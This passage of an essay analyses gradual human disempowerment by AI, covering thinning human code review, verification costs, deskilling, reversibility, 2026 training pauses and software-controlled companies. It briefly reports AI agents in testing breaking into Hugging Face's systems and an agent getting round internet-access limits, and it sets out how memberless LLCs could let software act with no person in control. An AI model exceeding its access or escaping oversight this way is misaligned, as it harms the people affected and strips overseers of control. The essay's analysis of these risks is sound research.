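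Still, this company approached its target in ten months. Slow adoption would also affect when decisions pass to AI systems more than whether they do. It would give people more time to notice the change and pass laws, but it would make each step easier to get used to.

### When checking becomes the slowest step

Suppose a chain of shops lets its agents make 2,000 purchasing decisions a day, and a person needs 12 minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take 400 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for 50 people. If the chain has five reviewers, they can check 200 decisions properly and ignore the other 1,800, or they can spend 72 seconds on each. If the agents then make twice as many decisions, the same reviewers can check 5% of them properly or spend 36 seconds on each.

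A sensible manager might tell reviewers to check only large or unusual orders, as managers often do with junior staff. People lose real authority only if reviewers check so few orders, or choose them so badly, that they miss decisions people would have wanted to change.

Human review became much thinner at the software company. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

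If these percentages and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, the total number of pull requests that people commented on rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7), while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11 ≈ 9).

The company's basic measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that were merged was essentially flat, according to He and colleagues, though they report in a footnote that it fell gradually from 91% to 85%. The revert rate, the share of changes that undid earlier ones, didn't rise.

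The company may never have needed the missing reviews, and these results are consistent with that. But the merge rate is poor evidence, because a careless reviewer approves more changes. The revert rate is better evidence, but developers only revert a change once somebody notices a problem. The study didn't measure failures that customers experienced, or how hard the code will be to maintain in a few years.

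The study supports a narrower claim, that human review became a bottleneck at one company, which coped mainly by letting work bypass it. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for AI tools, so other companies may change less. Nothing in the study suggests that the company had lost the ability to restore its old review rules.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that reviewers in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations were writing fewer comments per line of code, a change that the review rate alone would not show. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024, but by June 2026 they were writing only 46% as many comments per thousand lines on those requests, and 36% as many on requests with signs of AI use. Regular contributors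 were submitting a median of 183% more code, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, but spreading them over nearly three times as much code.

Other studies of open-source software differ on how much review AI-written code gets. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five coding agents it examined drew more comments on average than those from people. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI help closed without any explicit review. Both findings can be true, since a few heavily discussed requests can raise an average. At the software company, AI-written requests received about 9% more human comments than similar requests by the same developer in the same month. The growing volume of code may be leaving reviewers less attention for all of it, not just for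 the AI-written part.

Some staff at AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Such remarks are only anecdotes, but they come from people building the next AI systems.

### The cost of checking and the hollow economy

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies a similar idea to the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) In the paper's model, the cost of having AI do a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of having a person verify the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and on how long it takes to find out whether something worked. The model divides work into four zones by comparing these two costs.

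| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As automation gets cheaper, more work moves into the top row. If checking doesn't get cheaper too, much of that work will fall in the runaway risk zone, where a firm can make money by using AI output that nobody has checked.

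The chain of shops shows why a firm might do this even when checking would be worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour, so a 12-minute check costs $8, and every check catches any mistake. One decision in twenty is a mistake, and each mistake costs the chain $60 and its customers and suppliers another $140 in total. Checking would save the chain an average of $3 per decision, so it won't pay $8. But checking would save the chain, its customers and its suppliers a combined average of $10 per decision, so the check should happen.

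Catalini and colleagues call the harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality. If it accumulates, they expect a "hollow economy", in which measured output is enormous but less and less of it is what people want. The town, for example, might issue a record number of building permits for shopfronts that nobody likes.

The argument depends on checking remaining expensive. Some things are far easier to check than to produce, such as a completed sudoku or a mathematical proof written so that a computer can verify it. A firm can also have one AI system check another, as the software company did. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence when both systems share blind spots. Suppose 5% of an agent's decisions are wrong. If an independent checker misses one mistake in ten, 0.5% of decisions will be undetected mistakes. If the checker is a copy of the same model and misses eight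 in ten, the figure will be 4%.

Catalini and colleagues don't regard the hollow economy as inevitable. They think better verification tools, and laws that make firms pay for the harm they cause, could lead to an "augmented economy" instead. Finding out how much of today's work is in their runaway risk zone would require measuring the costs of particular tasks.

### Why institutions have served people

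A resident who no longer influences what the shops buy might still live well if the shops keep trying to please her. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the shops might stop, since institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work. The researchers think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. That limit on harmful beliefs would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on much of a society's culture. Human culture might still flourish while losing influence. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states.

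"Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, has been described as an early example of culture that machines help to preserve. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. However, Sydney first spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture can persist without human interest.

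The state is probably the most important case. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and do administrative work. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this need helped push states to educate their citizens and give them political rights. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which limits what even a dictator can do. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on AI for policing and administration would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

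Oil states are the closest existing comparison. Political scientists call a state a "rentier state" if it lives largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, rather than on taxing its citizens. Because its rulers don't need citizens' taxes, citizens have less leverage when they ask for a say in government. The rulers can also use that outside income to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI revenue to have a similar effect.

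Norway is a counterexample. It was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that a lot depends on which institutions a country has when the money arrives, which is encouraging for existing democracies. But Norway still needs teachers, nurses and taxpayers, and even the harshest oil monarchy needs soldiers. The comparison may therefore understate what would happen in a state that needed hardly anyone, and there is no historical example of one.

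Institutions also look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. Pensioners have votes, legal rights and relatives who care about them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these protections ultimately depend on officials, soldiers and taxpayers, who would also have lost their leverage. They may be right, but it is hard to know how long laws and moral commitments would last on their own. People have sometimes made considerable sacrifices to keep such commitments.

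### Owners and their AI advisers

People who owned the machines wouldn't need to work to keep their influence. A retired shareholder does no work for a company, but she receives dividends and can vote to replace its directors. If AI made companies far more productive, she could become rich enough to buy nearly anything she wanted, and companies would compete to sell it to her.

One reply is that ownership is formal authority, like that of the board members in the Production Web, who keep their seats but no longer understand what their companies do. Ownership also depends on courts and governments to enforce it, and it doesn't help people who own very little. A government could tax the owners and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. Redistribution would solve the economic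 problem only as long as the state kept serving its citizens.

Loyal AI advisers might protect people more effectively. In 2019, Paul Christiano described the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that if an AI system with bad goals has a strategy for gaining lasting influence over the future, people with similar resources and equally capable AI can use an analogous one. In the town, a farmer on the north road would have an adviser as capable as the delivery agent. The adviser could discover the market in van space, explain it to him, warn him what was coming, and negotiate a shared delivery contract with the other farms' advisers.

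Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related criticism of the gradual disempowerment argument in 2025. He argued that most of the concern would go away if everyone had a capable and loyal AI representative early enough. He also doubted that these pressures would disempower all of humanity, though he found it plausible that power would become concentrated in a smaller group.

This objection starts from the argument's own premise. If AI systems become better than people at making decisions, they should also become better at working out how people can avoid losing power.

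But good advice doesn't remove competitive pressure. The grocer's adviser might truthfully tell her that she will lose her shop unless she delegates as much as her rivals do. If each adviser serves only one client, their recommendations may together leave all the clients worse off. The advisers could try to negotiate an agreement among the shopkeepers, perhaps far more cheaply than lawyers could, but someone would have to enforce it.

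The farmer also lacks resources similar to his competitors', which Christiano's assumption requires, and he needs food, clean water and time to think, which their software does not. Christiano devoted much of his essay to ways the assumption could fail. An adviser could also gradually change what its client wants, a problem that Mitelut and colleagues raised.

Jan Kulveit responded to objections of this kind in a 2025 essay, "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches". He complained that people often hide the hard part of the problem, for example by assuming that future AI systems will solve it. This is a fair complaint about anyone who can't say how the advisers would help, but it doesn't show that the advisers couldn't help.

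### Who could step in

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a government would choose to stop the process, because companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, much as tobacco companies did for decades. Governments also compete with one another, so a government that kept people in charge of its army or economy might fear falling behind.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how a government could lose the ability to intervene. In the model, visible crises draw money and staff away from prevention, experts leave, and officials rely more on AI, which makes the lost capacity harder to rebuild. Human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 simulated years, or in 25 to 35 with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. These numbers come from the model's assumptions rather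 than from data about any real government, so they illustrate a possible feedback loop but can't serve as a forecast.

Buyers and lawmakers can also insist on human involvement. Some people already pay extra for handmade furniture, and they might also pay extra at a shop with a human manager. Laws require trained people to operate nuclear power stations. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits.

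People may require the wrong kind of human involvement. Customers at the Stockholm café bought their coffee from human baristas, but an AI agent chose the menu. Similarly, if a law requires a human signature, someone may sign the document without reading it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter requirement for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that research. If staff didn't understand a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 projects chosen at random would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If they didn't understand one project in twenty, the same chance would require 90 audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees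 have, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried their proposal at a leading AI company.

Governments have sometimes overcome competitive pressure through agreements. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out profitable chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though each country might have gained by continuing to use them. That was probably easier than restricting AI would be, because a few companies made most of the chemicals and were able to develop substitutes.

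### Which premises carry the argument

The argument depends most on premise 4, the claim that institutions serve people because they need people. Without it, the rest of the argument could also be true of a world where people supervise less and live better. The evidence for this premise is historical and indirect. Oil states make it plausible that governments neglect people they don't depend on, but Norway shows that this isn't inevitable. Nobody has observed a state that could do without its people altogether.

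Premise 5, that no outside body will intervene, is the least supported. It is a prediction about every government and every social movement, and it is based on incentives, stories and a simulation. But it would be enough for serious harm if a few large economies failed to act until it was too late to reverse the process.

The thinning of human review (premise 3) has the most direct evidence, but nearly all of it comes from software. Programmers keep detailed records of every change and can often undo a bad one in minutes, so thin review may do less harm there than in most industries. AI systems already do some work more cheaply than people, but the claim that they will decide better or more cheaply in most roles (premise 1) is still a forecast.

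The claim that firms that delegate will outcompete the rest (premise 2) is plausible but largely untested, and the argument only partly depends on it. The town hall, for example, has no competitors, and its council let an agent issue permits simply because the agent had performed well in its first year.

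## When people can no longer take decisions back

In her first week with an ordering agent, the grocer could have cancelled it and gone back to phoning wholesalers. If everyone in the town could always go back like this, they could undo any delegation that went badly. The case for worrying about gradual disempowerment therefore depends a lot on whether, and by how much, going back gets harder over time.

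### Three meanings of "unstoppable"

People who call a process unstoppable may mean that nobody can stop it, that stopping it would cause losses nobody could bear, or that nobody with the power to stop it wants to.

Suppose some residents ask the town council to close the market in van space. The council may be unable to, because the agents run on rented computers in several countries and nobody has a list of them. Or it might be able to close the market with one order, but the pharmacy's insulin would stop arriving the same day. Or closing the market might cause only a week of late parcels, but the councillors never vote on it because most of them are shopkeepers who profit from it.

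These situations need different remedies. A council that can't find the agents needs a register of them and the legal power to shut them down. If the town depends on the market to deliver insulin, it needs another way to deliver it. If the councillors don't want to act, the town needs new councillors.

Unwillingness to stop something matters even when people are still in control of it, because those who decide may not be the ones who suffer the consequences. Perhaps none of the shopkeepers lives on the north road. Unwillingness can also turn into inability. While the council does nothing, the drivers who knew the old routes find other jobs. By the time voters elect a council that wants to act, nobody may know how to run deliveries without the market.

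Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that people can often stop an AI system by switching it off, for example when a model runs on known machines that its operators can disconnect. But the common claim that people can always do this assumes that they notice the problem in time, can trace it to parts they can reach, and can interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Stopping one component may also leave the wider process running. If the delivery firm withdrew its agent, the shops' agents could go on trading with one another. Spare copies of a system keep a service going when one copy fails, but they also make the service harder to shut down.

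### What would make a loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and permanently losing every realistic means of regaining that influence. People might still be numerous and prosperous. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and a loss of control that ends don't meet this definition. People can have meaningful influence without supervising every machine, as long as their institutions let them challenge important decisions, set new objectives and change the arrangements.

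The definition separates how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki call the first *H*, a number from 0 to 1, and the second *Q*, the probability that people avoid permanent loss given that some hazardous process is under way. A patient under anaesthetic has almost no say in what the surgeons do but will very probably regain it by evening, so *H* is low and *Q* is high. *H* would be high and *Q* low in a country where people still made most decisions but had just given up their last means of overruling the machines. Sienicki and Sienicki do not say how to measure either quantity or how influence should be shared among people.

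They also warn against assuming that a long loss of control is permanent. If people haven't regained control after twenty years, they might still do so later. To call the loss permanent, someone would have to explain why every realistic way to regain control will remain unavailable.

A strict definition of permanent loss keeps people from calling every case of dependence a catastrophe, but it also makes permanence nearly impossible to confirm while anyone could still act on the finding. It is more practical to ask how long people would need to take a decision back, and what they would have to give up to do it. A loss that took thirty years to reverse would not be permanent, but many of the people affected would die before it was reversed.

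*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades a loss of control by its severity and persistence. Severity is how many people it affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt, which includes both preventing the AI system from doing more harm and halting the harm it has already set off. Persistence doesn't cover repairing the damage, which can take years even when the loss of control is easy to interrupt.

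They define three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as human extinction would be. They put the boundary between the first two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a threshold the United States government once used for cyberattacks of national importance.

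Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They used the same estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart can't show a loss of control that costs little but lasts a long time. One road, for example, might go without parcel deliveries for decades at a cost of a few thousand dollars a year. They left human disempowerment out of the analysis because it is so uncertain. Severity and persistence suit it well if they are measured separately, because in a gradual loss of control, severity could stay low for many years while persistence kept rising.

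### How a fallback disappears

Persistence can rise without anyone noticing, as an example with invented numbers shows. A water utility has 100 operators who can run its pumps and valves by hand, and it needs 40 of them to keep the water flowing if its AI system fails. The system works well, so the utility stops replacing operators. Each year it loses 15% of those who remain, because they retire, change jobs or forget how to do the work. After *t* years it has 100 × 0.85^*t* capable operators. That number falls to 40 when *t* = ln 0.4 / ln 0.85, about 5.6 years.

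| Year | No new operators | Three trained each year | Six trained each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 61 | 69 | 77 |
| 6 | 38 | 50 | 63 |
| 9 | 23 | 39 | 54 |
| 15 | 9 | 27 | 45 |

Customers see no difference between year 5 and year 6. The water pressure is the same, and their bills may even have gone down. But if the AI system failed in year 6, the utility couldn't run the network by hand.

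Training three people a year only delays this to about year 8.5. Training six a year prevents it, because the number of operators then levels off at 6/0.15 = 40, but that leaves no margin for illness or holidays. If a fifth of the operators might be unavailable on any given day, the utility needs 50 and so must train seven or eight a year.

Drills would slow the loss but not stop it. Suppose that 5 percentage points of the 15% annual loss come from operators who still work for the utility but have forgotten how to run it by hand. If regular drills kept all of them competent, the annual loss would be 10%, and the utility would fall below 40 operators after 8.7 years instead of 5.6. With drills, the utility could also maintain a minimum staff of 40 by training only four people a year. Without them, it could have 40 operators on its list but fewer who can do the job.

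The utility could still rebuild its staff after year 5.6. Suppose each operator can train one newcomer over two years, and no one leaves during the rebuilding. If the utility starts in year 8 with 27 operators, it will have 54 two years later. If it waits until year 15, when it has 9, it will need six years to get above 40. If it waits until about year 28, it will have fewer than one operator on average, and someone may have to learn the work from manuals or from another utility.

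The equipment for manual control can be lost in the same way. Valves that nobody turns by hand may seize up, and the utility may build new pumping stations without manual controls to save money. Then even 100 well-trained operators couldn't run the network by hand.

In the 2000s the United States government had to relearn how to make a classified material, codenamed Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish nuclear warheads and had last made in the 1980s. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the agency responsible had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency had a large budget and a strong reason to persist, and it made Fogbank again, but only after a delay of about a year and tens of millions of dollars in extra costs.

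### Doctors who had got used to AI

The best-known evidence that AI itself makes skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to point out possible growths. The centres used the AI only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

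Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for nearly 28 years on average.

This was an observational study without a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed between autumn and winter. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). One possible explanation is that the doctors were busier and more tired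 in the second period, which had at least 1,382 colonoscopies, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, which suggests that any extra misses were mostly of less dangerous growths.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

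| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest decline, and the less experienced doctors may have improved because they had up to two more years of practice. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the different results.

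Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken performance only while doctors use it regularly. If so, people could recover the skill fairly quickly, though perhaps not in time for an emergency on the first day without AI.

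A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, also found no decline over three years at a single centre, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, notes that developers of the AI system were on the study team. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that all the doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

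Even if the Polish result is correct, hospitals might be right to keep using AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If AI raises detection by eight points when it is on and lowers it by six when it is off, patients benefit overall as long as it is on for more than about 43% of examinations. A hospital would therefore have good reason to leave it on all the time. Its doctors would then get no practice without it, so switching it off would do more harm.

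### Programmers who would rather not go back

People can also become unwilling to work without AI while they still know how. METR (2026) described such a case in February. Its earlier study, using data from early 2025, had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 20%. METR began a new experiment that August with more programmers and newer tools, but significantly more programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR concluded that the new experiment's results were an unreliable guide to how much AI helps.

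The missing programmers probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI saves half of all programmers 40% of their time and the other half nothing, so the true average is 20%. If half of those who benefit refuse to take part in the study, the average saving among those who do take part will be only about 13%.

METR reported an increase in refusals to work without AI but still collected data, so refusal was less widespread than The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* makes it sound. METR also did not show that anyone had lost the ability to program unaided. A programmer might refuse for the same reason an accountant would refuse to spend a week without spreadsheets. The case is evidence that people become unwilling to go back, and it appeared only months after METR found that earlier tools made people slower. If employers come to expect the output that AI makes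 possible, individual programmers may also find that going back puts them at too great a disadvantage.

### Services that hold one another up

A service is harder to stop when other services depend on it, and harder to restart when it also depends on them. For example, electricity keeps telephones working, and repair crews use telephones to coordinate work on power lines. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how poor communication can delay repairs, and how those delays can make communication even worse.

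On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, explained the outage in a post called "More details about the October 4 outage". During routine maintenance, a command meant to check the capacity of the company's internal network disconnected all its data centres instead. A program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. The computers that tell the internet where to find Facebook then automatically disconnected themselves from the internet because they couldn't reach the data centres.

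The failure also disabled many of the tools engineers would normally have used to fix it. The company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures made it hard to get in and to alter the equipment. Engineers also couldn't turn everything back on at once, because a sudden jump in power use could have damaged the electrical systems.

The company had practised for failures by taking whole data centres offline, and Janardhan credited these drills with helping staff bring services back safely. But the company had never rehearsed the loss of the entire network. No AI agents were involved, and people who understood the system repaired it the same day. The recovery would presumably have taken longer if AI agents had run the network for ten years and the engineers had left.

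### Stopping alone, and forgetting

How much a firm loses by giving up AI depends on whether its competitors give it up too. Suppose every delivery firm in a town earns a profit of $3 on each $100 of sales, and going back to human route planners would raise its costs by 4%. A firm that did this alone would spend about $101 to earn $100, and if it raised its prices, customers would go elsewhere. If a law required all the firms to do it, they could all charge about 4% more and stay in business. The change might therefore cost the town very little, even if no firm could afford to make it alone.

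People may also stop wanting to go back because they forget what they had. Suppose a tenth of the town's residents leave or die each year, and newcomers replace them. After ten years, only about 35% of residents (0.9¹⁰) will remember when vans served the north road, and some of those will have stopped thinking about it. Chin and colleagues count giving up on a goal after one failure as one of the ways to lose control. The town could easily guard against this by keeping a public list of services that agents have dropped, with the reasons. The list wouldn't bring the vans back, but a new council would know that they used to run.

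### The pauses of 2026

AI companies showed several times in 2026 that they could still stop some of their own systems. In July, OpenAI reported that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. Only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring, so OpenAI noticed the problem, paused access and wrote new tests.

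In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. The company's policy also required a pause once a model reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had placed an unreleased model called Astra at that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs, research and customer products continued. OpenAI later reported restarting the large run on 28 August.

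Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

It is unclear whether that September pause has ended. Willison recorded the release of a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in late October. But OpenAI may have finished training Terra before the pause, and it ranks Terra two levels below its Astra models.

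OpenAI also changed what happens when its staff are unsure. Under the monitoring system it described in August, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. They therefore don't have to prove that an activity is dangerous before stopping it, which should make unwillingness to stop it less of an obstacle. This is still much slower than the automatic pause that halted the futures market in 2010.

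These pauses are good evidence against the claim that nobody can or will stop advanced AI, but weaker evidence that a town that depends on it could stop using it. OpenAI kept its customer products running, so no hospital or delivery firm had to manage without them. The companies also stopped work that their own staff had started recently and still understood. A harder test would be to withdraw an AI system from customers who had relied on it for years and had dismissed the people who used to do its work.

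### Skills that nobody misses

People have given up many skills without regretting it. Few engineers can use a slide rule, and few drivers can shoe a horse. Lift operators have almost vanished, and passengers press the buttons themselves. An effort begun in 1950 to preserve all these skills would have wasted a lot of money.

The lift is a reassuring case partly because passengers still choose the floor. When operators disappeared, people lost only the skill of carrying out that decision. An engineer who can't use a slide rule can also use another calculator if the first one breaks. Losing a skill is more dangerous when people need it to judge whether a machine is working properly, or to take over when nothing else can.

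Navigation by the stars is an intermediate case. The US Naval Academy dropped its full course in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill obsolete. In 2015 it brought back some lessons, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. The gap seems to have done little harm, and it was easy to close because textbooks, instruments and experienced navigators still existed. A society can let most people forget a skill as long as a few keep practising it and can teach the others in time.

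So it would make little sense to preserve every skill that AI replaces. The town could do without people who remember wholesalers' telephone numbers, but it would be sensible to keep some who can plan a delivery route, read a permit application and judge whether an agent's reasons for refusing it are sound.

### Testing the way back

Moon and Boudreaux propose testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. To pass, it would have to maintain human expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and the arrangements through which people deliberate. A council with plenty of experts could still fail if it no longer held meetings at which they could disagree. For critical areas such as infrastructure, the military and democratic government, Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of humans among those whose agreement decides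 a matter.

The proposal does not specify how to run such an assessment. The water utility could switch its AI system to observing only, without telling its operators the date in advance, and have the operators run the network for two days. It would record how long they took to gain control, how many homes lost water, and what the exercise cost. The exercise could itself cause harm, so the utility might start with one district or a simulator. The town council could have clerks decide a month's permit applications without the agent, then compare the delays and approved designs with those from when the agent was in use.

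Margaret Mitchell, the Hugging Face researcher who worries about unpractised skills, told CBS News that companies should add "strategic friction", meaning planned points where a person has to take part in the work. This would give people practice all year instead of once during a drill. But it slows the work a little every day, so a firm under competitive pressure has a reason to remove it.

Drills have a similar weakness, because the utility pays for them while its customers get much of the benefit. A regulator could require drills and publish the results, as regulators already do with stress tests of large banks. It would have to test neighbouring utilities together. If five utilities each planned to call back the same 40 retired operators in an emergency, each could pass a drill held on a different day, but only one could keep its water running if a fault in a shared AI system stopped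 all five at once.

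## What AI-run activities still need from people

The market in van space needs almost nothing from the townspeople, but it depends on many people elsewhere. Power station crews keep its agents' rented computers running, technicians replace the parts that fail, and somebody signed a lease on each building.

An AI-run activity is self-sufficient if it can obtain money, computing, power, hardware and repair without human work. Even if the Stockholm café made a profit, it would not be self-sufficient, because it would still need its baristas and the people who bake its bread. Few activities could be self-sufficient unless their suppliers were too, so it makes sense to apply the idea to a whole population of AI systems. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR called a population of AI systems, together with its machinery, self-sufficient if it could keep making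 more copies of itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died. This test is stricter than the one the van market would have to pass, since a market can keep going without growing.

Nothing comes close to passing either test in late 2026. The times in this table are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Input | Who supplies it in late 2026 | How soon a refusal would take effect | What would make people unnecessary |
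|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Customers, owners, lenders and banks | Minutes if a bank freezes the account, years if there are savings elsewhere | AI-run customers, and money that no bank holds |
| Legal standing | Registries, courts and the people named on company documents | Months or years, because someone has to bring a case | Laws that accept a company with no people in it |
| Computing | Cloud companies and AI developers | Seconds after someone closes the account | Machines the activity controls, and its own copy of a model |
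| Electricity | Power stations and grid operators | Seconds, or a day or two with generators | A private power plant that robots can maintain |
| Chips | A few manufacturers with thousands of suppliers | Years, because old chips keep working | Automated mines and chip factories |
| Buildings | Landowners, planning officials and construction crews | At once for a new building, slowly for an existing one | Robots that can build, on land nobody can take back |
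| Repair | Technicians, electricians and plumbers | Days to months | Cheap robots that can repair machines, including one another |

### Money

AI-run activities still get most of their money from people. Andon Labs provided the budget for Luna's shop and could stop funding it, and a bank could freeze the shop's account.

Cryptocurrency makes AI systems less dependent on banks. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that Bitcoin lets software do business for itself, without a bank or a link to any existing person's finances. An agent that held $60,000 in Bitcoin and spent $1,000 a month on computing could run for five years without earning anything, if Bitcoin's price held steady.

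In practice, an AI system usually needs a person to handle its money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a large following on social media, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the funds. Most landlords and power companies also want ordinary currency, and in most rich countries the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency must verify their customers' identities.

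### Companies without people

An AI system generally can't own property or be a party to a contract, but it can make contracts for someone who can. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no person knows about it. The contract binds whoever uses the programs, so if the grocer's agent buys van space, the grocer owes the money.

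The law professor Shawn Bayern worked out how a company could take the grocer's place. The method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules. Someone sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts rules that oblige it to do whatever a certain program decides, transfers some property to it, and then resigns. Bayern (2021), in *In the Company of Robots*, describes the result as an LLC with no members and only software in control, and says the program needn't be intelligent. The program still isn't a legal person, but it controls the LLC, which is one.

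The method remains largely untested in court. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, and lawyers disagree about whether a company's own rules can override this. In a 2019 summary for Oxford Law Blogs, Bayern suggests the simpler solution of keeping one cooperative person as the sole member, since everyone accepts that an LLC can have just one. That person would keep the formal authority to change the company's rules but might never use it, and could sign a contract promising not to.

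LoPucki (2018) wrote in *Algorithmic Entities* that such companies could own property, hire lawyers, spend money on political campaigns and pay people to do any work that has to happen offline. LoPucki expected them to prosper first in crime, because an algorithm has no body to arrest or imprison.

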